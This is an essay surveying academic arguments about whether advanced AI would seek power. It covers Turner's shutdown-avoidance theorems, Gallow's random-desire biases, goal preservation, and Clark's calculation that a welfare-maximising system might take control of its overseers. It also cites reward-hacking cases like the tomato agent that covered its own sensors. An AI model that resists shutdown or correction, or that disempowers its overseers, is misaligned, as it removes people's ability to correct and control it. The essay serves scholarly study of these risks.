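Bostrom's phrase "a wide range of final goals" doesn't specify how wide the range is. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), gives a way to count the goals in that range. It uses Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of an agent making a series of choices. In these models, the world is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, and the action and the current state together determine the probability of each possible next state.

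A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. The discount rate, γ, sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.5, a reward's value halves with each step the agent has to wait for it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most discounted reward possible.

In a simple example, an agent chooses once between a shutdown state and three other end states, and stays in the chosen state forever. The reward for each state is drawn at random from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest reward. Avoiding shutdown is therefore best in three cases out of four. With k other end states, it is best in k/(k+1) of cases, or about 99.9% when k is 1,000.

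Turner and colleagues count in a way that doesn't assume goals are drawn at random, since developers don't choose them that way. They start with any reward function, such as one that gives 10 to shutdown and 3, 2 and 1 to the other end states. These numbers can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and the agent does better by avoiding shutdown in the other 18, which is again three-quarters. Any four different numbers would give the same result.

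In the theorems, "most reward functions" means most of the ways of swapping one reward function's numbers among the states. "Most" is a little weaker here than in everyday use, because it requires only that at least as many of these swaps support a claim as contradict it, so a tie is enough.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the average value that an agent could achieve from there:

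Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, and the factor at the front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, because it can only collect that state's reward, which averages 1/2. In the small case, the agent has a power of 4/5 before it chooses, because it can take the best of four random rewards, and the best of n such rewards averages n/(n+1).

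The general theorems compare the futures open to the agent after each of two actions. Suppose that swapping some states' labels turns every future open after going left into one open after going right. If a reward function favours going left, swapping those states' rewards gives one that favours going right. So at least as many reward functions favour going right as going left, and more do if going right also leaves open further futures that could be optimal.

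Turner and colleagues consider an agent that maximises only its average reward in the long run. They prove that, for any given state where the agent could stay for ever, most reward functions make it best not to stay there, if there are at least two other such states. Shutdown is a state the agent can't leave, so the agent usually does best to avoid entering it. In Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost gets a "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most have nothing to do with the game's score.

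### What the theorems require

These results hold only for agents with optimal policies in finite worlds that they can observe completely. The world must also have a symmetry in which one set of futures contains a copy of another. The result about shutdown treats shutdown as a single state that the agent cannot leave.

Whether a goal gives an agent reason to seek power also depends on the agent's patience. Turner's explainer *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* describes an agent that can either eat sweets now or wait and then choose between chocolate and hugging a friend. Waiting is a state with its own reward, so if the agent cares only about the next step, waiting is best for half of all reward functions. If it cares a great deal about the future, waiting is best for two-thirds of them, because two of the three final outcomes require waiting.

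Even then, the option with more power is not always the best one. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent that goes north can reach any of three end states, while one that goes north-east can reach only two of them. Going north gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the better choice only when the end state that can't be reached from the north-east has the highest reward, which happens one time in three. Otherwise it is a detour. In the same way, a family that wants to live in its home village gains nothing by first moving to a city with more options.

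Turner and colleagues wrote that their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". They only conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, and said that nobody yet understood formally when power-seeking would disempower other agents. The theorems do not connect avoiding shutdown with taking over the world.

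### From perfect agents to trained ones

An earlier paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2016) dealt with resources directly. In their model, an agent that doesn't care what happens in some region will still strip it of resources if taking them gains it more than it uses up. Turner notes in his explainer that their result assumes the agent's goals depend on resources. Turner and colleagues don't make that assumption, so their theorems show less about resources.

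Later work tried to remove the requirement that agents be optimal, which no large AI system is. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents ranging from optimal to random, including ones that learn. They found that many ways of making decisions are "retargetable", roughly meaning that changing the agent's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. For example, an agent might accept the first outcome it rates at 5 or more. If it rates the four end states 10, 3, 2 and 1, it will accept only the one rated 10, and in 18 of the 24 ways of swapping the ratings that one isn't shutdown. This is the same count as for an optimal agent, even though this agent never looks for the best outcome.

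In a 2023 paper, Krakovna and Kramar used a model closer to how developers make AI systems. They assume that a trained agent learns one of the many goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. According to Clark's summary, they argue mathematically that such an agent will probably avoid shutdown if it faces that choice in a new situation. They report no experiment, and they take for granted that training produces an agent with a goal.

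Turner now doubts that the 2021 paper helps predict what AI systems will do. In 2021 he told the podcast AXRP that maximising an objective seemed "an unnatural or improper frame" for the properties that people want from a transformative AI system. In May 2023 he added a warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that it gives a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward does.

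In the theorems, the reward function is the agent's goal. In real training, reward is a signal that the training software uses to adjust the system, and the system may not end up pursuing it. A child who practises the piano for sweets may grow up to love music and lose interest in sweets. Turner wrote that his work with Tadepalli treats reward more realistically.

His criticism doesn't affect the mathematics, and it does little to weaken Omohundro's argument, which is about whatever goals a system has, however it got them. But it makes the theorems much harder to use for forecasting. In the small case, three-quarters of the ways of swapping the rewards favour avoiding shutdown. That would mean a 75% chance that a real system avoids shutdown only if training were equally likely to produce each arrangement of rewards. Developers are trying to produce the other quarter, and the count doesn't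 indicate how often they will succeed.

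## The case that useful power need not be pursued

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that because certain things would help many agents, those agents will probably pursue them. Several philosophers more or less accept that power would help, but deny that this means the agents will probably pursue it.

The philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims, each stronger than the one before:

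1. **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

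The argument for catastrophe depends on the last of these, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly argued for the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Most people want some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Most people would probably fail if they tried, but Thorstad adds that they do not much want to either.

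The example works because Thorstad has other values that weigh against the robbery. A system with only one goal would have no such values, and the argument for catastrophe is about systems whose developers failed to give them the right values. Thorstad answers that the burden is on anyone who predicts disempowerment to show that AI systems will care so little about people that they would disempower them to gain power, and that this doesn't follow from power being useful.

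Even an agent with no scruples might not pursue power, because it would have to give up other things to get it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow writes in *Instrumental Convergence?* that being a billionaire might help him, but he won't try to become one because the wealth is worth less to him than the time it would take.

Defenders reply that a superintelligence could get power while giving up much less than a person would. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what an agent wants, so nobody can call the sacrifice small without assuming something about the agent's goals. This is only partly right. A superintelligence might need far less time than a person to make a billion dollars, whatever its goals were, though how much it would mind spending that time does depend on its goals.

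### Useful compared with what

Even the claim that power would help is less clear than it sounds. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals, and Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what "promotes" means. A natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this definition needs a baseline for comparison.

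In one of Sharadin's examples, Artie will get a job if he writes to either the department head or the dean, but not if he writes to the president of the college. Writing to the department head guarantees him the job but doesn't raise his chances, since he would otherwise have written to the dean. Sharadin's solution is to compare actions in pairs. Writing to the department head rather than the president promotes Artie's goal, but writing to the department head rather than the dean does not.

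On this view, the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete, because whether it does depends on the alternative. Suppose a system searching for a cancer drug has a 60% chance of success with the computers it has, an 80% chance if it asks for more, and only a 75% chance if it seizes every data centre on Earth, because people would fight back. Seizing the data centres would improve its chances compared with carrying on as before, but asking would improve them more.

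Sharadin's conclusion that instrumental convergence arguments give us no reason to be scared goes too far. The pairwise account requires defenders to compare extreme measures with a system's other options, and sometimes the extreme measures would be better. If nobody could fight back, for instance, seizing the data centres might give the system a 99% chance of success. Sharadin also suspects that any such reasons would be very weak, which is a separate and probably more important point.

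### How misaligned a system would have to be

Defenders of the power-seeking argument usually cite misalignment as the reason a system would pursue useful power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad would not be surprised if developers built systems that were misaligned to some degree, but he thinks ordinary misalignment is too mild to support that conclusion. For example, a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous.

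He describes two kinds that would be serious enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", a system gives human disempowerment much less weight than it should. In "rapid swamping", it may give disempowerment substantial weight, but it values something else so much that an achievable amount of that thing would outweigh the loss.

Whether a small error is harmless depends on how a system adds up what it values. Suppose the tea-loving system counts disempowerment as a loss of a million points and each extra cup that people drink as a gain of one. If taking control would get people to drink ten million more cups, the gain outweighs the loss. But if the system stops caring about tea after the first thousand cups, it can gain at most a thousand points from tea, which is never enough to outweigh the loss. So Thorstad's example is reassuring only for systems that limit how much small gains can add up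 to.

Researchers have many examples of training that went wrong. One team rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see the plants. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue the keys themselves, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Stuart Russell imagines the same kind of mistake on a larger scale, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone alive several tumours because that is the fastest way to test its drugs.

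Thorstad replies that these accidents happened to very simple systems. Language models are trained on text about nearly every subject, so they have learned that people who ask for a cure for cancer don't want tumours. He put Russell's case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available, and it refused at once, citing the harm to people.

But the refusal is evidence of what GPT-4o understood, not of what a system with real power would do. A fraudster can explain why fraud is wrong, and a system hiding its goals would give the same answer as an honest one. In an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and argues that we can't simply assume superintelligent systems would lack the motivation. That is fair, but we can't assume they would have it either, and the way to find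 out is to test how models behave when a goal conflicts with a moral rule.

Thorstad also sets his opponents a demanding standard, since Catastrophic Goal Pursuit says that a wide range of agents would be *likely* to go this far, but a modest chance would be enough to matter. If 100 systems each had an independent 1% chance of a catastrophic motive, the chance that at least one had it would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real systems share training data and methods, so their motives would not be independent, and a system with the motive might lack the means. Even so, a 1% chance of permanently losing control of the future would be very high by the standards people apply to aircraft and power stations.

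This doesn't refute Thorstad, who argues only that the leading arguments fail to establish their conclusion, not that it is false. He wants the conclusion's defenders to say more about how developers will design and train these systems, because it is "hard to prove something from nothing".

### Shutdown, conquest and Dreamland

In 2021, Turner and colleagues proved that avoiding shutdown is best for most possible goals. The theorem seemed to make it possible to predict something about an AI's behaviour without knowing how its developers would train it. Thorstad does not dispute the proof, but he has three objections to using it as support for catastrophic pursuit.

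The theorem concerns shutdown, not conquest. Most people would rather not die, but very few want to rule the world. In the argument for catastrophe, resistance to shutdown normally explains why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try. A system that wanted to keep its options open might even have a reason to avoid conquest, because a world without people has fewer agents to trade or work with.

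Thorstad objects with the example of a region he calls Dreamland. An agent can enter Dreamland but never leave, and once inside it can move freely among many harmless states, such as counting sheep. By the theorem's own reasoning, most agents should want to go there.

The theorem's small example, with shutdown and three other end states, shows why. If we add 96 end states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep, up to a different number in each, there are 100 end states in total. Then 96 agents in 100 would choose to count sheep, three would choose one of the original alternatives to shutdown, and one would shut down.

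This leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then developers could easily remove the threat by telling their systems about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the 96 states are nearly the same and would value them about equally. Thorstad has a lot of sympathy for this second answer, but accepting it means abandoning the counting argument. If the 96 states count as a single outcome, that outcome is best for one agent in five instead of 96 in 100. And if an agent doesn't care how many states Dreamland contains, we have no reason to expect it to avoid shutdown just because shutdown is only one state.

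The dilemma is a serious problem for arguments that count states, but it does not affect Omohundro's older argument. A system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi has no use for Dreamland, however many sheep it contains, because it could not calculate any digits there. It has a reason to avoid shutdown because it could not calculate digits then either. Both conclusions follow from the goal itself, without counting states.

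Thorstad's remaining objection is to counting goals by swapping an agent's values among the outcomes. An agent acts on the values it has, so the swapped versions matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. In Thorstad's example, he meets an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. These numbers can be matched to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the best choice is a crime. That does not mean Thorstad had a three-quarters chance of becoming a criminal, because his values were not assigned at random but shaped by his upbringing and his ability to learn right from wrong.

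A defender can answer that human parents get a lot of help from human nature, while AI developers don't know how reliably their methods produce the values they want. That may well be true, but it is a claim about training, and the theorem doesn't support it.

### What random desires favour

Gallow concedes more to the defenders. He grants that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, has desires and that they are effectively random, then asks whether we could still predict anything about her choices.

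Gallow's model assigns each complete way the world could go a number for how well it would satisfy Sia's desires. The numbers are random and independent, and all have the same expected value. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Gallow proves that, for any two acts, she is just as likely to prefer the first as the second. If her only options were to exterminate humanity or to take up dancing, she would be equally likely to choose either.

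When she has more options or a series of choices, three biases appear. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to many different outcomes, its expected utility is an average of many random numbers, which tends to be middling. An act with one certain outcome is more often extreme, and so more often the best (or the worst) on the list. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities:

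√(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

This is 1 for an act whose outcome is certain, and √(4 × 1/16), or 1/2, for an act with four equally likely outcomes. If Sia has to choose between one act of the first kind and two of the second, the act with the certain outcome is best about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%.

Gallow sees no reason to think that gaining power generally leaves less to chance. New technology and a smarter mind would make Sia's future harder to predict, and the results of a plan to wipe out humanity could depend heavily on how people responded.

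If Sia's desires are random, she will also tend to want to keep them, as Bostrom expected. Suppose that she will later choose B if she changes her desires, but can choose either A or B if she keeps them. She is then comparing one future in which her desires have changed with two in which they haven't. If the values of all three futures come from the same distribution, there is a two in three chance that the best is one in which she keeps her desires.

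The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. If Sia could win a different prize on each of 100 days, and taking one ended the game, taking the first day's prize would be best for only about one set of desires in 100. This is close to what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow shows that it is not the same as a bias towards staying alive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. With a limit of ten rounds, she has 11 plans, ten of which start with pulling the trigger. If each plan is equally likely to be best, she will probably play.

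These biases don't make extermination likely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either. Gallow concludes that the biases support Bostrom's fears weakly at best.

A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that comparing individual plans is the wrong test. In the example with four end states, shutdown is as likely as not to be better than any given one of the other three, yet avoiding shutdown is still best three times in four. Likewise, any two of Sia's plans could be evenly matched even if nearly all of the best plans began with improving her technology. Gallow answered that there is a bias towards plans involving power, because there are more of them, and a bias against them, because they leave more to chance. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the commenter's example.

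Gallow's results show that whether random desires favor power depends on the situation, not that such desires are indifferent to power. He also randomizes desires over every detail of how the future unfolds, so Sia is as likely to care about the order in which she does things as about what they achieve. But developers usually train systems to get results, and power is more useful to an agent that cares about results than to one that cares about every step along the way.

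### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Gallow found the bias towards keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires one to keep one's desires.

Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice from a friend. It is hard to say when she was irrational, because she passed up no cake on Monday and no longer had the goal on Tuesday. Southan, Ward and Semler conclude that an agent that drops a goal never fails to do what one of its own goals requires. Their conclusion is about means-rationality, which is choosing suitable means to an end. Bostrom's thesis does not rely on ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons.

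A critic answers with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and Marian knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic argues that not pressing it would be irrational, because she still wants a blue wall and needs to press the button to get one. The paper anticipates this objection and replies that an agent can rationally set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have, because the failure comes only after the goal has gone. The critic thinks Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still has the goal and doesn't press the button, rather than on the second, when the wall goes unpainted.

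The critic seems to be right, at least about the kind of agent that worries people. An agent that judges the whole future by its present goal will see that if it loses the goal, there will be no blue wall. An agent that instead judges each moment by whatever goal it will have by then would want to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve, as another participant in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* pointed out.

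In the same discussion, Southan accepted that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that AI systems might keep their goals for reasons the paper doesn't cover. Southan claimed only that dropping a goal would not be irrational. This gives developers little assurance that a system would let them correct its goals, because refusing could also be rational.

### One kind of intelligence or two

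A system might also change its goals because it thought about them and judged them bad. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that anything intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be able to do this. They think the usual argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The capability claim depends on general intelligence, which is the kind humans have but to a greater degree, while the orthogonality thesis depends on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal a system is given.

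They compare a foot soldier with an army's general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier, and it threatens nobody because it never considers anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step back and notice that people can switch it off. But if it can step back that far, it is unclear why it would not also consider whether winning at chess is worth killing for.

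Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary super-program for the board game Go. Writers who fear AI suppose that such a program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and even "I should kill all humans", but seem to suppose that it could not think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts but not the third.

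In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that the program could consider all of these thoughts without having to accept them. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that belief is false. Whether the program accepts that killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means. If it means winning fewer games, the program will correctly judge the statement false. If it means causing more suffering than pleasure, the program may agree and go ahead anyway, because it doesn't care about suffering.

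Reflection alone would not help, since a system needs a standard for judging whether one goal is better than another. A system that wants paperclips would judge goals by how many paperclips they lead to, and the goal it already has would nearly always lead to the most. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the system adopts nature conservation as its goal, and promises it a mountain of paperclips if it does. The system would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

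Häggström argues that moral insight could stop such a system only if three things were true: moral facts exist that don't depend on anyone's goals, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Even if all three were true, people might not be safe. Bostrom has pointed out that if morality required maximizing pleasure, a superintelligence might convert us into matter that feels more of it.

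Häggström does not rule out this escape, but he thinks it only reduces the risk. For example, someone who put the risk at 10% before considering the escape, and who saw a 20% chance that all three conditions hold, would lower their estimate to 8%. His own estimate of the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years is roughly 10%.

Häggström's argument is stronger. A superintelligence would presumably outperform people at moral reasoning too, so Müller and Cannon are right that it could think about its goals. But skill at moral reasoning does not guarantee that it would care about the conclusions. Müller and Cannon consider the possibility of moral insight without moral motivation, and object that anyone who relies on it must defend it. Anyone who assumes that insight would bring motivation must also defend that assumption.

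Their hope is more plausible for a system with many loosely defined values, like a person, than for one whose only goal is to make paperclips. People usually rethink a goal because it conflicts with something else they care about, and a system that learned from human writing might have plenty of such conflicts. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with an intermediate possibility, that only some goals would survive long reflection. Developers would then need to give a system initial goals close enough to a good one that would survive. Müller and Cannon end by saying that they could be wrong, and that the stakes are high enough to make the risk worth investigating.

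### What a human veto costs

The replies so far don't explain why a system that avoids shutdown would also take power from people. Clark's argument about human interference helps to explain this, because people can switch a system off or change its goal. Clark also has an answer to Gallow, whose results depend on how likely each possible desire is. The risk of interference lowers the chance of achieving any goal that takes time, so Clark's argument doesn't depend on which goals are likely.

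A system might respond to this risk by obeying so well that nobody wants to overrule it, or by removing the people in its way. Its choice would depend on the drawbacks of each response.

Clark calculates part of this loss for a system that cares about human welfare. Suppose its goal is the total welfare of eight billion people, and a thousand of them can overrule it. If it took control of those thousand and ruined their lives completely, total welfare would fall by only one part in eight million. The takeover would still serve the system's goal if removing their veto raised total welfare by more than that, after accounting for the resources spent on the takeover. So a sincere concern for welfare would hardly discourage it from taking control of its overseers.

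This result depends heavily on the assumption that only the overseers are harmed. If losing control of the future made everyone on Earth just 0.01% worse off, the total loss would be 800 times as large as the loss from ruining a thousand lives. The calculation also assumes that welfare adds up across people, so it does not cover a system that refuses to violate anyone's rights even to increase total welfare. It also leaves out systems that value being corrected, which would have a reason to leave even a few overseers in charge.

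Clark's argument also requires the system to have complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed building AI systems with deliberate gaps in their preferences so that they would not resist shutdown. Clark acknowledges that the argument would not apply to such a system.

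## Whether a superintelligence would be a goal-seeking agent at all

The motive claim assumes that a superintelligence would have goals about the world and plan to achieve them. If it only answered questions, power would be no use to it, however intelligent it was. Some defenders of the claim argue that a superintelligence couldn't be like this, because any sufficiently capable system must act like an expected utility maximiser or others could exploit it.

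### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one unit of money to swap what it has for something it prefers. The agent starts with A, and a trader offers it C in exchange for A and one unit. It accepts, then trades C and a unit for B, and finally B and a unit for A. The agent has A again but is three units poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle until the agent's money runs out. Philosophers call this a money pump. Omohundro's traveller, who drives in circles between three cities, is the same case with fuel in place of money.

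To get from money pumps to expected utility, defenders use a theorem by John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. An agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
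- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The argument is that a trader could exploit an agent that broke any of these conditions, and that developers and competitors would weed out exploitable systems. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) examines the case for each condition as a requirement of rationality, not as a prediction about AI systems.

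*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) examines the theorems that defenders of the argument cite and finds that none supports it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about exploitation. Some results about betting do concern exploitation, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Another result assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley mainly challenges the assumption that an agent's preferences are complete. Someone might be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If it doesn't, they have a "preferential gap" between the two, and their preferences are incomplete.

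A trader might try to exploit this gap. The owner of the egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, having no preference either way, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. But their preferences don't require them to make both trades. Thornley points out that they can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, they would refuse the egg alone. He argues that an agent that knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead can always follow this policy without acting against its preferences.

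This policy avoids the money pump, but it may not keep an agent's preferences incomplete in practice. After the first trade, the owner behaves as if they preferred the album to the egg. An agent that makes many choices under this policy could increasingly behave as if its preferences were complete.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump for completeness does work for predicting what AI systems will do. He still rejects the larger argument, partly because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that breaks this condition might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten chance of some disaster, and the same to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. This may be odd, but it isn't a guaranteed loss.

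Bales also doubts that competition would remove every exploitable preference. Suppose a company's three board members rank three plans from best to worst. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies with boards like this survive in highly competitive markets, probably because hardly anyone is in a position to exploit the cycle. A fraudster would find it easier to lie to the company than to exploit its board's preferences. An AI system would also need computing power to make all its preferences consistent, and might do better to use that power to understand the stock market.

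His last objection is the most damaging. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. We can still describe it as maximising expected utility if we assume it valued the banana most at the first trade, the carrot most at the second and the apple most at the third. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so we would learn nothing about what a superintelligence will do from knowing that it maximises expected utility.

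Bales accepts the weaker claim that development will push systems towards consistency, especially in situations that they often meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. But a consistent system whose only goal was to translate a sentence within the next second would have no time to use extra resources, such as a power station. Whether a system has reason to seek power depends much more on how far its goals extend in time and space than on how consistent they are.

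### Superintelligence as a set of services

Eric Drexler, who proposed the molecular assemblers, thinks nearly all useful goals can be limited ones. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes superintelligence as a large collection of services. One might translate documents, another design engines, and another predict which designs people would object to. Some would build new services on request, so the collection could grow to cover everything a single superintelligent agent could do for people, including AI research, without any system in it needing an overall goal.

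Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to argue against the claim that a superintelligence would seek power. The thesis implies that a superintelligence can have a goal as limited as translating one book by Friday, and seizing power would only waste its time. Developers who penalise wasted computing power would also tend to train such behaviour out of a system. Drexler compares this to building a racing car, which can't carry a busload of passengers because its designers left out everything that didn't make it faster.

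The services could also check each other. Some would propose plans and others would look for faults, with different training and no memory of earlier cases. A plan could deceive people only if every critic joined in the deception. If each of ten critics independently had an 80% chance of joining in, the chance that all ten would is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Critics built from similar models would not be independent, which is why Drexler wants them to be diverse.

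In his essay *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, Drexler applies the idea to language models. He says they show "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role. Large projects could work as they do in human organisations. Some models would draft plans, people would choose one, and other models would carry out parts of it with limited authority and resources.

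Drexler argues that the burden of proof favours him, because his opponents must show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerously agentic, while he only needs to show that some safe designs exist. That is the right burden if the question is whether a superintelligence *must* be a dangerous agent. But one dangerous agent would be enough for a catastrophe, and the existence of a safe design would not stop someone from building it. Drexler concedes much of this in his 2019 report. He expects that people will build general-purpose agents unless something actively prevents it, and that advanced services would make them easier to build. He hopes that people would by then have superintelligent services to help them keep such agents under control.

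### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, wants to build a powerful system that has no goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how much harm another AI's proposed action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

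Language models are a poor starting point for a superintelligence without goals of its own, because they learn to imitate people, who have goals, and developers then reward them for answers that people like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing both steps. Instead of learning from the sentence "this drug is safe", the system would learn from a record that a certain company claimed on a certain date that the drug was safe. It would then learn to explain people's lies and ambitions rather than imitate them. Training would score its predictions only against fixed data, never by what happened after people acted on them. The system might correctly predict that its forecast would cause a panic, but training would never have rewarded it for causing or preventing one.

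Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a catastrophe despite the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training does not reward that coordination. For example, if a disaster required 20 particular wrong answers, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be 10^−20. Real errors often share a cause, so the true probability could be far higher. The proof also assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training might produce, and the 2026 paper leaves open exactly how to turn ordinary text into suitable records.

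Turning a Scientist AI into an agent would be easy. Someone could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, carry out that action, tell it the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025, and their 2026 design puts any agency that people need into separate code that they can inspect. A person would then have chosen the goal and others could read it, but the design would not stop that person from choosing a terrible one.

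### Whether someone must build in a drive to dominate

Yann LeCun's objection applies even to systems that act in the world. He holds that a machine would want to dominate or to preserve itself only if someone built in that drive. One reason to agree with him is that animals got such drives from evolution, because those that didn't look after themselves left few descendants. Training adjusts an AI model to do better at its tasks, and the model isn't normally scored on its own survival. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* likens AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, in which people select for traits such as cooperativeness. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, writes that language models with no questions to answer will "just sit there impassively until the end of time".

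These are good reasons not to expect an AI to want power for its own sake, but Omohundro and Bostrom don't assume that it would. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it couldn't play chess while off, not because it fears death. LeCun's point still matters, because a reason like the robot's disappears once the task is finished, whereas an animal's drive to survive would persist.

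Developers could also build in a drive accidentally. Drexler and Bengio warn that language models learn from the writing of people who value survival and power, and may imitate them. Drexler thinks these imitated drives would be easier to correct than evolved ones, because they depend on context and further training can change them.

### Goals in ordinary language

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that developers can align agents built around language models more reliably than agents that learn their goals from rewards. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes how these language agents work. A user states an objective in ordinary language, the model makes a plan, and the wider system carries out the plan and updates it as results come in.

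The agent that put a bucket over its head instead of watering tomatoes was guided only by a score. A language agent would have an instruction to keep the tomatoes healthy and a model that knows what people mean by that. People could also read its plan before it acted. The language agent's advantage shrinks if developers also reward the model for finishing tasks, because it may then learn goals that appear in no instruction. Even a clear instruction can be dangerous, such as "make as much money as you can".

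### Why people build agents anyway

Whether or not intelligence requires agency, Tarsney expects people to choose increasingly agentic systems, because a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour. Bengio and colleagues cite Stuart Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth around 10 quadrillion dollars. They add that competition may lead companies and countries to accept risks they would otherwise avoid.

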